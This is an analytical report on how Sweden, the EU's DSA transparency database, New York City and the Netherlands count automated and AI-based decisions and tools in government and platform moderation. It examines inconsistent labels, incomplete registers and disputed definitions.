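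The zero also depends on the threshold. Six agencies used AI for something, and three used it within their automated processes: the Tax Agency, the employment service and the Council for Higher Education. They used it to choose cases for checking, send cases to officers or sort incoming information. The Tax Agency's AI, for example, sorts the comments people add to their tax returns so that each reaches an officer with the right expertise.

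Sorting comments probably makes little difference to anyone's tax bill. Choosing whom to investigate can matter a lot, as it did in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. Riksrevisionen's definition still excludes this use because the AI does not issue the decision. A count with a threshold as low as Canada's would probably include some of these uses.

Sweden does not appear to have repeated the count. Riksrevisionen (2025) followed up this audit and 26 others, but it does such follow-ups to see what the government and agencies have done about its recommendations. The inspectorate for social insurance has since reviewed automation and AI, but only in that field, according to *Svar på ISF-rapport* (2026), a short reply from Försäkringskassan, the Social Insurance Agency.

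The zero is no longer a reliable guide to the present. *Är myndigheterna rustade för AI-transformationen?* (Birath, 2024), a survey for the trade union Akavia, found that just over half of Sweden's largest agencies used AI and that the rest planned to. Because the survey counted agencies, it does not show whether AI has begun to make any decisions. Försäkringskassan (2026) describes a gradual move from its established automation towards more advanced use of data and AI.

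### Private decisions in a public database

The EU's count is far larger and covers a different kind of decision. When a platform removes a post, hides a product listing or suspends an account, the DSA requires it to send the user a "statement of reasons". Platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission has run since 25 September 2023.

Companies make the decisions in the EU database, usually under their own terms of service, and the state's role is to require a record. These decisions therefore cannot be added to the Swedish figures, which measure automation in government. But the database shows what happens when a law requires a record of every decision, with a field for automation in each record.

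The platform states in each record whether software detected the content. It also marks the decision as not automated, partly automated or fully automated. The second field resembles Sweden's distinction between officers' decisions and fully automated ones, but adds the partly automated category.

In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms for the previous 180 days. The platforms had marked 43% of the statements, about 1.6 billion, as fully automated. At this rate, the database receives as many statements in a week as the Swedish agencies made decisions in a year.

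According to a monthly breakdown on an independent website, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, a few marketplaces account for most of the decisions, so much of the data has little to do with what people say online. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Each removal counts the same as an account suspension, so the 43% depends heavily on how a few shopping services label their records.

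### Comparing the database with the platforms' own reports

Platforms also have to publish periodic transparency reports of their moderation totals. The European Commission introduced a standard template for these reports, which platforms first used for the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, used the new reports to check the database. They compared all 630 million records that eight large social media platforms had filed in those six months with those platforms' reports for the same period.

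One comparison concerned actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms of service. The two totals should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
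| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

YouTube's report and the database have almost exactly the same figures for advertisements, but for videos and other user content the report has about 176 times as many actions. Someone who used only the database would conclude that YouTube moderates advertisements and hardly anything else. X files records in the database only for illegal content that someone has notified it about, so the database is missing all the enforcement of X's own rules that appears in X's report.

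The reports together contain about 794 million of these actions, and the database contains about 625 million. If the reports are right, the database is roughly 79% complete for this group. Few registers allow even a rough estimate of completeness. But both sets of figures come from the companies, so comparing them cannot reveal an action that a company left out of both.

### What the platforms mark as automated

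The automation labels are less reliable than the counts. Trujillo and colleagues found that, at the extremes, TikTok marked 91% of its records as fully automated and X marked nearly all of its own as manual.

X's labels are hard to believe. According to its records, X decided almost every case on the day the user created the content and used no automation. It also labelled the content in almost all of them as synthetic media, a category for artificially generated material, and in only a few dozen as text. X's transparency report was much more detailed and consistent, and the researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the report and the database records.

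Meta's Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no record in the database as fully automated. Pinterest marked about 99% of its records as partly automated decisions about content that people had detected, although it reported very high levels of full automation in its own report.

Some of these differences may come from disagreement about what "partly" means. To test this, Trujillo and colleagues merged the partly and fully automated records into one category and compared the shares again. The difference for Facebook shrank to a fairly small one, which suggests that Meta uses "partly automated" in the database for much of what it calls automated in its reports. But large differences remained for Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube, all of which reported more automation than their records showed.

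The automated share differed greatly even for YouTube's advertisements, where the number of actions matched so well. Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two proportions on a scale from 0 to about 3.14, was 1.5, roughly the distance between 100% and 54%. The company had evidently counted the same events in both places but described them differently.

Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies that had already found the mismatch between the reports and the database at X, Facebook and Instagram. The studies also found that platforms favoured vague categories and seldom filled in optional fields. Later work found the same problems a year after the database opened, and the standard template for the reports has not removed them.

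### Late records and missing errors

A live total also depends on when platforms file. In the period Trujillo and colleagues studied, X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, then spread the backlog over the following months, so its median delay was 31 days. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of nearly 18 days. A weekly rise in records may therefore mean only that a platform has filed delayed ones.

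As in Sweden, the number of automated decisions doesn't measure how many were correct, but the DSA requires large platforms to publish some measures of how well their automated moderation works. Most reported near-perfect accuracy, which is the share of all items that the software classifies correctly. Accuracy can mislead when violations are rare. If one video in 100 breaks the rules, software that approves every video is 99% accurate.

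Recall, the share of actual violations that the software catches, is more informative than accuracy. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% but a recall of 52%. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements and 0.15% for user content. A recall of 0.15% would mean that YouTube's software misses almost every violation in user content, which is hard to reconcile with the scale of its moderation. YouTube may have calculated recall in an unusual way.

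Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that nearly 50 million moderation decisions had been overturned after users challenged them, citing figures the European Commission published in February 2026. This total is weak evidence of the error rate among decisions that users never challenged, including those they never noticed.

### What individual records make possible

The Swedish count shows how many decisions were made, which a list of 112 processes would not. But Riksrevisionen collected totals through a questionnaire, so outsiders cannot reclassify the individual decisions. The EU database publishes a record of each decision, including dates. Trujillo and colleagues used these dates to show that X's supposedly manual decisions were implausibly fast, which they could not have seen from a yearly total.

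The Swedish auditors, in turn, had better access. They interviewed staff, read internal analyses and learned that officers were supposed to ignore errors outside their assigned task. Trujillo and colleagues worked from public data, so they could show that two figures didn't match but usually not which was right or why they differed. An auditor with access to a platform's moderation system could sample records and see what the software and the staff had done in each case.

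Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the European Commission define manual, partly automated and fully automated moderation more precisely, and that software check the transparency reports for errors before publication. Such checks would catch a missing field or a wrong language code, but not a correctly formatted label that is false, such as "not automated" on a decision that software made.

Such labels can change the total substantially. Facebook and Instagram filed 237 million of the 630 million records. If Meta had marked half of its records as fully automated, the fully automated share across all eight platforms would have risen by about 19 percentage points, without any change in how they moderate.

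## New York City: an inventory held up by its definition

New York City counts tools, not individual decisions, and a task force there spent 18 months without settling which tools to count. In August 2017 James Vacca, chair of the city council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) reports that Vacca had been unable to answer constituents who asked about the results of such systems.

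That December the council dropped the demand for source code and asked for a task force instead. The resulting law, Local Law 49 of 2018, required the task force to recommend criteria for which automated decision systems the city should oversee. The task force also had to propose ways for people to get explanations of decisions, for the city to detect and remedy discrimination, and for agencies to publish information about their systems. The members could not make much progress on any of this until they knew what counted as a system.

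### A task force without a list

Richardson describes automated decision systems as using algorithms or other data-driven techniques to assist or replace official decision-making. Taken literally, this covers a spreadsheet formula, and perhaps the calculator an official uses to work out a payment. People feared that the city would have to review thousands of such tools and lose sight of the systems that mattered. But a narrow definition would let an agency say that a tool it preferred not to discuss was out of scope.

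In April 2019, almost eleven months after the mayor named the task force's members, city officials told a council hearing that they still had no definition. They also couldn't identify a single system for the task force to study in detail, according to a news article reposted by techyes.

The members had little power to press for more. The report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) notes that Local Law 49 did not require agencies to disclose anything that would reveal proprietary information, interfere with law enforcement or compromise public safety. Twelve agencies and offices, including the police, gave the task force briefings or advice, but an agency chooses what to present in a briefing. Officials could not say which tools belonged on a list without a definition, and members could not try out a definition on real tools because they had no list.

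Outsiders managed to name some systems. A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a chart of automated systems it knew the city used. The city comptroller had already written to the task force's chairs about eight types of system.

The task force reported in November 2019. It recommended building agencies' expertise, widening public discussion and giving the city a formal structure for managing these systems. It acknowledged that its members had not agreed on every issue. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that the task force found no quick answers, even on how to define the term.

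Two weeks later, AI Now published the critics' shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes*. It was written before the official report came out, so it does not respond to the official findings point by point. It concludes that the public record of the task force's work was insufficient, and it criticizes the city for holding three community meetings without giving details of them on the task force's website. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) was harsher, dismissing the official recommendations as broad ideas that had not required a task force.

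The shadow report also offers its own definition, based largely on a system's purpose. It covers data-driven technologies that automate human procedures to predict, identify, surveil, detect or target people. Its examples include predictive policing, fraud detection and the algorithms that match pupils with schools. A fairly crude formula could count if an agency used it to pick people out.

### From an algorithms officer to a yearly report

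On the day the task force reported, Mayor Bill de Blasio issued an executive order creating an algorithms management and policy officer. Richardson called this an attempt to appear to have acted, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). The order did lead to a count. Agencies reported 23 tools to the city for 2020, and the city published 16 of them, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), which covers a later state audit.

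The next mayor, Eric Adams, abolished the post in 2022 and gave the work to a new Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI). By then the New York City Council had written the reporting duty into law. *Local Law 35* (2022) requires each agency to report each year any algorithmic tool it used even once in the previous calendar year.

Under New York City's law, an algorithmic tool must be based on machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or "other similar methods of data analysis". The agency must also use it to make or help make decisions that materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests. Because a tool only has to help make a decision, the technology requirement is the main limit on what counts. The law excludes calculators, spellcheckers, spreadsheets and electronic communications by name, along with tools for internal matters such as ordering office supplies.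 Agencies must withhold information that would endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation.

The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation (OTI) gives worked examples in its latest report, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). It considers an automated web form for a benefit whose eligibility criteria come from state law. OTI accepts that the form assists in decisions that matter to people, but excludes it because applying predetermined criteria is not data analysis. The hypothetical benefits office could therefore leave out its rule engine. OTI also excludes a dashboard of performance figures that managers use to move staff between parts of the city, but it includes a chatbot that answers residents' questions.

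### 86 tools

| Calendar year | Agencies reporting at least one tool | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 31 |
| 2023 | 14 | 46 |
| 2024 | 13 | 55 |
| 2025 | 19 | 86 |

The 2025 figures, published in March 2026, were still the latest in November, when Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) cited them.

Part of the long-term growth may come from asking more offices to report. In October 2024 an official said OTI worked with 45 agencies and had recently brought in 24 more offices, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). But that explains little of the 56% jump in 2025, when only two offices were new to reporting and contributed two tools in total. The rest of the increase came from agencies the city already covered, which may have adopted more tools or become better at reporting them.

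Of the 58 agencies that took part for 2025, 39 reported no tools, including the departments of buildings, finance and probation, and the housing authority. The police department reported three tools, and the health department reported the most, with 17.

An entry in the inventory can be almost any kind of tool. The Administration for Children's Services, the city's child-welfare agency, uses a machine-learning model to rank open investigations by the likelihood that a child will suffer severe harm. The agency has about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality-assurance unit can review about 3,000, so the model largely determines which ones get a second look. The inventory counts this model as one tool, the same as Mirage, which the city comptroller's office reported for adding captions to its social media videos.

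For 2025, OTI asked agencies to give each tool one of four levels of autonomy:

- **Informative:** staff can use or ignore the output.
- **Supervised:** the tool acts only with an employee's permission.
- **Monitored:** the tool acts unless an employee overrides it.
- **Fully autonomous:** the tool acts without any employee intervention.

These levels partly overlap with the six roles that Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards distinguish, and they make the list more useful, but they do not measure how much depends on a tool. The child-welfare agency labelled its ranking model "informative", the lowest level, while the comptroller's office labelled the captioning tool "monitored". Sorting the list by autonomy would therefore rank the captioning tool above the child-welfare model.

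### What the state's auditors found

New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published an audit of the city's AI governance in 2023. It covered January 2019 to November 2022, mostly before the yearly reports under Local Law 35. The auditors looked at the Administration for Children's Services, the police, and the departments of education and buildings. They concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI, according to City & State.

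The official list left out several tools. The education department had not reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to draw up personalised lesson plans. The probation department had reported its tools for 2020, but the city left them out of the public report, saying they did not need to be disclosed. If the city was right, leaving them out was a correct use of the definition. Readers of the published list could not judge whether it was right, because the tools weren't on it.

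The buildings department said it used no AI itself, but it allowed the private inspectors it approves to use AI when examining building façades. It did not think it was responsible for overseeing that use and kept no record of which tools the inspectors used. Local Law 35 covers only tools that agencies use themselves, so a broader definition of "tool" would not have added the inspectors' tools to the list.

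The auditors found that only the child-welfare agency kept detailed records of its AI tools. An agency without such records would have to rebuild its list each year from what its staff remembered or disclosed.

City officials have described the reporting more favourably. At the October 2024 hearing, Alex Foard of OTI said that agencies had complied fully in all four years of reporting. This seems to mean that every agency had submitted a return, not necessarily that the returns were complete. Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked why the reports no longer gave the number of tools identified alongside the number reported. Foard attributed the change to the move from the executive order to the new arrangements, according to citymeetings.nyc (2024). The change removed a figure that might have alerted readers to another gap like the one between 23 and 16.

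In an August 2026 follow-up, DiNapoli's office found that the city had only partially implemented each of the audit's three recommendations. Smart Cities Dive reports that there was still no consensus on the definition of AI. DiNapoli said that New York still had no full list of the AI tools its agencies use, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The auditors were also concerned that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. OTI replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools, but a record number does not show that the list is complete.

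### The new office

In November 2025 the council passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act, which City & State (2025) counts as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of algorithms. The main bill passed 48 to 0, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The bill creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and order corrections.

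A second bill requires the office to publish a list of every AI system it has assessed before deployment, and a third sets citywide standards for matters such as fairness testing and privacy. The yearly reporting under Local Law 35 continues and is to become part of the new office's work, according to the New York City Council (2025).

This could make the city less reliant on agencies to classify their own tools, because someone outside the agency would examine each tool. But the length of the new list will depend on how many assessments the office can complete. The office was due to be in place by June 2026. City & State reported that by late August the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

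### A spreadsheet that ranks inspections

Suppose a city department has 5,000 old façades to inspect and enough inspectors for 500. An official builds a spreadsheet that gives each building points for its age, height and past complaints, and inspectors visit the 500 with the most points. If the points are badly chosen, a building with a loose cornice can rank 501st, and nobody inspects it before the cornice falls.

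This spreadsheet is an automated decision system under the broad wording associated with Local Law 49. It probably also meets the shadow report's definition, since the department uses it to predict danger and ration a scarce service. The department would have good grounds to leave it out under Local Law 35, however. The official chose the points by judgment, which OTI would probably treat as predetermined criteria, and spreadsheets are among the law's named exclusions.

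Now suppose the official had instead derived the points by running a statistical regression, which estimates which characteristics go with which outcomes, on past inspections. OTI's examples of tools that count include an index that an agency builds this way and uses to decide which clients to serve first, so there would be a good case for listing the spreadsheet. Yet if the regression produced the same points that the official would have guessed, both versions would rank every building identically, and the people walking underneath would face the same risk.

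The exclusion ends by describing tools that do not materially affect the public, and it is also unclear whether this description applies to everything excluded or only to tools for internal management. If it applies to everything, a spreadsheet that materially affects the public is not automatically excluded, but it would still have to pass the technology test.

The case for a narrow definition is mostly practical. A large department may have thousands of working spreadsheets, and OTI asks for up to 18 items of information about each tool. Staff would probably be careless if they had to describe every formula, and few people would read the whole list. The argument for a broad definition is that readers cannot look up a tool that an agency left off, and they can filter a long list by purpose or autonomy. This argument seems stronger than the practical one for tools that seriously affect people,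 and much weaker for all others.

New York's definition has not kept trivial tools out anyway. The city's list includes the captioning software but need not include a form that decides who gets a benefit. Both results follow because the city first asks what technique a tool uses. It could instead list any tool, however simple, that helps decide who is inspected, investigated, paid or refused. That test would exclude the captioning software and include the spreadsheet.

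Someone would still have to judge the effects, and an agency judging its own tools has a reason to play them down. California limits its state inventory to high-risk systems and relies on agencies to make the same judgment. New York's new office could judge independently, but its public list will cover only AI systems it assesses before deployment. A spreadsheet the department already uses would probably be left off, since it may not count as AI and the office would not have assessed it before deployment.

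## The Netherlands: from Amsterdam's register to a national one

The Dutch national register covers far more kinds of software than New York's narrow definition of a tool does, including programs that only apply fixed rules. New York's agencies have to report their tools, but no law requires Dutch agencies to use the register. Amsterdam had tried a register before the national one, at the same time as Helsinki.

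### The first two city registers

In September 2020 the two cities each opened a website listing AI systems they used. An entry described a system's purpose in plain language and set out the data it used, how it processed them, what the city had done to prevent discrimination and other harms, and how staff supervised it. Residents could find a contact there and send comments.

The registers opened with fewer than ten systems between them. Amsterdam listed three. One checked whether drivers had paid for parking, another sorted residents' complaints about public spaces, and the third estimated which reports of illegal holiday lets were worth investigating first. Helsinki listed mainly chatbots and library services. Only the holiday-let system served a similar purpose to the one in the childcare-benefits scandal, where officials used a score to choose whom to scrutinise.

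The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers in a 2020 editorial, *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. He saw them as a step towards treating AI as an ordinary city service that residents can look up and question like any other.

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had done fieldwork on the use of technology in welfare states, replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). They agreed people could learn a lot from the registers about how cities use AI. But they thought calling AI normal made it seem apolitical, at a time when welfare authorities had already harmed people with such systems. They warned of "ethics theater", in which a city looks responsible because it publishes careful descriptions of a few systems, while nobody debates whether it should use such systems.

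Their disagreement is partly about what would happen next, and Amsterdam's later record offers some support to both sides. The city now has more entries in the national register than any other municipality. However, its own audit office reported in 2023 that the city's political leaders were not making the difficult decisions about whether to use particular algorithms, which the audit office considered political choices. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of the ten largest Dutch municipalities for the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, cites this finding.

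Bagchi also describes ProKid+, an algorithm that Amsterdam used to predict which young people were likely to commit crimes. The city has stopped using it, but the programme it belonged to still has an entry in the national register. The entry does not make clear what kind of algorithm is involved, so a reader could find it and still miss the most important information, which is close to what Cath and Jansen feared.

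### What the national register covers

The national government opened its Algorithm Register to all public bodies in December 2022. The register sorts entries into three categories. The totals below are for 5 June 2026 and come from the register's *Dashboard* (2026).

| Category | What belongs in it | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | AI that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk | 41 |
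| Impactful algorithms | Algorithms that directly affect people or businesses | 653 |
| Other algorithms | Algorithms that a public body chooses to publish anyway | 757 |

An impactful algorithm does not have to be AI. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gives the example of fairly simple programs that award benefits or claim them back. The hypothetical benefits office would therefore list its rule engine in the Dutch register, though New York and the American federal government would let it leave the program out. The AP's *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) also contrasts the register, which is supposed to show what public bodies use, with the planned EU database, which is organised mainly around the products that suppliers bring to market.

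One registered system belongs to CIBG, a health ministry agency that keeps the official list of doctors, nurses and other health professionals. They have to renew their registration periodically, and CIBG uses an AI model to pick out the renewal applications that are more likely to fail to meet the legal requirements.

Suppose two nurses apply to renew their registration on the same day and the model selects only one. The selected nurse faces a closer check and may have to prove things that the other does not. The Swedish auditors would not have counted this as an automated decision, because the model has not refused anyone. In the Netherlands, the model counts as impactful because that category includes algorithms that estimate risks in order to direct inspections. CIBG would also have to judge whether the model is high-risk under the AI Act, which depends on whether the areas listed in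 the Act cover renewing a professional registration.

### Deadlines that ministries set themselves

Registration is voluntary, so the government relies on promises from ministries, and it was unclear what the main promise covered. The Netherlands Court of Audit understood national policy to mean that ministries would publish all impactful AI systems by the end of 2025. When members of parliament asked about this, the state secretary responsible for digital affairs replied that ministries had promised to register at least their high-risk systems by then, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a record of questions and answers from the lower house.

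Parliament then asked every ministry for a plan covering impactful algorithms too. The economic affairs ministry aimed to register at least one impactful algorithm from each of its organisations that had any by the end of 2025, and all of them by March 2026 (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). The infrastructure ministry set the same first target but planned to finish some time in 2026 (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2025). In July 2025 the infrastructure ministry had three entries in the register, none of them high-risk or impactful.

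The economic affairs ministry's letter gives figures for how many algorithms some agencies had and how many of those they had published in the register. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which handles business subsidies, searched its operations, identified 38 algorithms and published nine of them. The competition regulator had about 50 algorithms, none of which it considered high-risk or impactful, and had published two. It planned to publish another 10 to 20 to show that it uses algorithms responsibly.

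This doesn't mean that either body broke its promise, since they are allowed to leave out algorithms with little effect on anyone. But it helps explain why "other algorithms" is the largest category. If the competition regulator published all 50, the register would grow by 48 entries, but readers would learn nothing more about the algorithms that affect people directly.

### Growth before and after a deadline

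The register grew by 40%, from 1,034 entries in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026. (The three categories add up to one more than this, with no explanation on the dashboard.) Over the same period the number of participating organisations rose by only 9%, from 471 to 513, so most of the growth probably came from organisations that had already joined.

The register gained about 54 entries a month between July and December 2025 and about 27 a month between December and May, which suggests that the end-of-year deadline mattered. Public bodies probably worked through a backlog of older systems and then slowed down, since they are unlikely to have halved the rate at which they adopted algorithms that winter. A researcher who used the register to measure how quickly Dutch government is automating would therefore mostly be measuring how quickly public bodies register their algorithms.

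### 433 systems or 266

Two organisations tried to count the government's AI in 2024 without relying on the register alone. One was the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which asked 70 central government bodies to list every AI system they used, were trying out or had tried out in the previous five years. All 70 replied. The Court's full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), counts 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

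*Transparency on the use of AI applications in government* (2024), by the Dutch applied research institute TNO, covers the whole public sector, including municipalities. It reports 266 applications, of which 102 were in use. TNO had found 75 applications in 2019. *Municipalities lead the way in public deployment of AI* (2024), a summary by VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, attributes 105 of the 266 to municipalities and five to central government.

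| | Court of Audit | TNO |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies covered | 70 in central government | The public sector generally |
| All AI systems or applications | 433 | 266 |
| In use | 120 | 102 |
| Attributed to central government | 433 | 5 |
| Generative AI | 73 | 8 |
| Share also in the register | 5% | Over 43% |

The gap between 433 and five probably comes partly from how each organisation defined central government. The Court of Audit included agencies, the police and independent public bodies, and the two heaviest users it found were the police, with 23 systems in use, and the employee insurance agency UWV, with 10. TNO seems to have included little more than the ministries. A later TNO study, *Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI* (Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues, 2025), put ministries under "central government" and listed agencies and independent bodies separately. If the 2024 study did the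 same, it would have counted most of the Court's systems under other headings.

But that cannot explain the whole difference. Outside the municipalities, TNO found 161 applications under all headings. Even if all of them were also on the Court's list, TNO's list would still lack 272 of the Court's 433 systems, assuming the two organisations counted the same sort of thing.

The Court of Audit's and TNO's counts may not be comparable. The Court received reports of everything from antivirus software to fraud detection, while TNO was looking for applications in public services. TNO had also tightened its definition of AI since its previous study. The Court used the AI Act's definition and left out simple rule-based programs, so old software of that kind does not inflate its total.

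How each organisation collected its information probably mattered more. The Court questioned named bodies and followed up on missing answers. TNO invited public bodies to respond to a survey, which was open until the end of February 2024, according to the trade magazine Computable. An agency with a half-finished experiment had little reason to report it to TNO.

The figures for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, show how much TNO could miss. Computable reported that TNO found eight applications in 2024 and suspected that the real number was higher. In the same year, a much smaller group of organisations reported 73 to the Court of Audit, although only eight were in use. Hoekstra and colleagues found 81 applications across government in 2025, about ten times TNO's count from the year before. Some of that increase was surely real, but most of it could have come from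 better searching.

### Is the register 5% complete?

The Court of Audit found only 22 of the 433 systems in the register, which is the source of the widely repeated 5%. TNO's figure of over 43% does not contradict this, because the two percentages measure different things. Hoekstra and colleagues used the register as one of their sources, and TNO may well have done so in 2024. If it did, its percentage would overstate how complete the register is, because any system found through the register is already registered.

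The 5% figure is too low as a measure of compliance because the total it is based on includes finished experiments and internal tools that nobody had to register. If all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, the register would have covered 18% of them, and even some of those 120 were probably outside its scope. The state secretary likewise objected in answers to the Tweede Kamer that the Court's report made it hard to estimate what share of the systems that should be registered was missing.

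UWV, for example, told the Court that it was using ten AI systems. It later removed three from its own list because they were AI features in common office software, such as the planning tool Trello, and it had switched them off. Of the systems it was using, four served clients directly, and all four were in the register. The register therefore included every UWV system that clients encounter, but only 40% of the ten that UWV first reported.

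Other bodies look worse on any measure. Organisations under the infrastructure ministry reported 84 AI systems to the Court, but a year later the ministry could cite only three entries in the register. The comparison is rough, because the Court's figure includes abandoned experiments and covers organisations that report separately, such as the rail network's manager. Still, it seems unlikely that none of the 84 systems directly affected a person or a business.

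The Court did not check whether the bodies' own lists were correct or complete. Some of the people it interviewed were unsure what AI they had, and one organisation worried that suppliers were adding AI to ordinary software without its knowledge. The true total could therefore be higher than 433, but nobody in government seems to have a better count. The state secretary told parliament that the ministry had no access to the information the Court had collected.

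### The advantage of a low classification

Each body also decides for itself how risky its systems are. When the Court of Audit asked about the 287 systems in use or still being tested, the bodies rated 155 as minimal risk under the AI Act, 60 as limited risk and 30 as high risk. They did not know how to classify the other 42.

A high-risk system has to meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and risk management, while a minimal-risk system has no further obligations under the Act. "There's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk," Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, said in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*. He called for some form of outside control. The incentive also affects the register, because the ministries' firmest promise covered only high-risk systems. An agency that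 chose a lower category could avoid both the legal requirements and the 2025 deadline.

The Court did not show that any agency had done this deliberately, but it did find that agencies classified similar systems differently. Three organisations used AI to compare fingerprints, and one rated it as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. There may be an innocent explanation, since the AI Act classifies systems by their use, and unlocking a door is different from identifying a suspect. Several organisations also said that their ratings were provisional. One had rated its simpler systems as minimal risk for the time being and expected to change some ratings once it had assessed the systems properly.

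For 155 of the 287 systems, the organisations had made no risk assessment or did not know whether they had. Their ratings of these systems can have been little more than guesses. The state secretary answered that each body is responsible for classifying its systems correctly, and that regulators would check compliance once the Netherlands had appointed them under the AI Act.

This makes it hard to interpret the number of high-risk systems in the register, which stood at 41 by June 2026, less than 3% of all entries across every level of government. Dutch public bodies may use very little high-risk AI, or they may have classified much of it as something else. Readers cannot tell from the register which is the case.

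### Municipalities that list nothing

The 70 bodies in the Court's survey did not include municipalities, which account for most of the register. When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reviewed registration in July 2025, it found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, as had more than three quarters of independent administrative bodies, which carry out public tasks at some distance from a ministry. Public bodies had assessed the effect on fundamental rights for only 5% of registered algorithms, so readers could rarely learn from an entry whether anyone had considered discrimination or other rights before using the algorithm.

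Municipalities have improved since then. In June 2026, 148 of the 342 municipalities on the Algorithm Register's dashboard (43%) had no entries, and most of these had joined the register but not published anything. The next report from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), came out in February. Its main chapter, on recruitment, found that employers and applicants were both using AI much more.

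A municipality with no entries in the register may still use algorithms. Breda had none in the register in 2025, although journalists had reported in 2024 that it was combining data without a legal basis to look for fraud and organised crime in poor neighbourhoods. Rotterdam had 18 entries, while its own audit office had identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms. Bagchi adds that nearly all municipalities use software to check parking or to compare faces with passport photographs, but only some register it.

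### Asking ten cities for their documents

Bits of Freedom tested the ten largest municipalities in another way. It used the Dutch freedom-of-information law to request their impact assessments for all algorithms in use since the start of 2022 that profile people by risk or detect fraud. It chose this over the simpler request for a list of all their algorithms because the law only gives access to documents that already exist, and a municipality without such a list does not have to make one.

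Municipalities have four weeks to decide on a request and can extend this by two. Only Nijmegen answered within the legal deadline, according to Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*, released with the study.

| Municipality | Entries in 2025 | Entries in June 2026 | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | 69 | Three to four months late |
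| Utrecht | 41 | 45 | Three to four months late |
| The Hague | 37 | 43 | No documents after more than six months |
| Rotterdam | 18 | 28 | About six months late, after a formal warning |
| Groningen | 15 | 15 | Slightly late |
| Tilburg | 13 | 13 | Had no impact assessments |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 6 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Almere | 1 | 15 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Breda | 0 | 2 | No documents after more than six months |
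| Nijmegen | 0 | 4 | On time |

The one municipality that met the deadline for answering Bits of Freedom's request had registered no algorithms at the time, so a long list of entries is not a reliable sign that a city can account for its algorithms. Amsterdam and Utrecht were late but released by far the most documents, and they volunteered material on relevant algorithms that Bits of Freedom had not asked about. Eindhoven first objected that the request was too large and that only one of its employees knew about the algorithms concerned, then said a month later that it did not use any.

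Late answers alone are weak evidence of disorder, since only 18% of municipalities in a 2024 survey by the municipal association handled all their freedom-of-information requests on time, whatever the subject. The reasons for the delays are stronger evidence. Bagchi found that a striking number of the municipalities that answered late struggled even to establish which algorithms with a serious effect on people they were using, which they would need to know to fill in a register correctly.

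Four municipalities eventually gave Bits of Freedom usable documents, covering 11 algorithms or data analyses. Seven were for finding rule-breaking and four for offering help, for example to people with debts. Most applied simple rules, for example to find everyone whose savings exceed the limit for a benefit. None made decisions without a human, although Bagchi doubts that the human adds much when staff use the algorithm to save time.

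### Should registration be compulsory?

The AP and Bits of Freedom both want the law to require registration. The AP argued in July 2025 that, with 1,000 algorithms in the register, the pioneering phase was over and a legal duty was the next step. Bits of Freedom also wants to require municipalities to publish their impact assessments, and it rejects the argument that this would reveal sensitive information.

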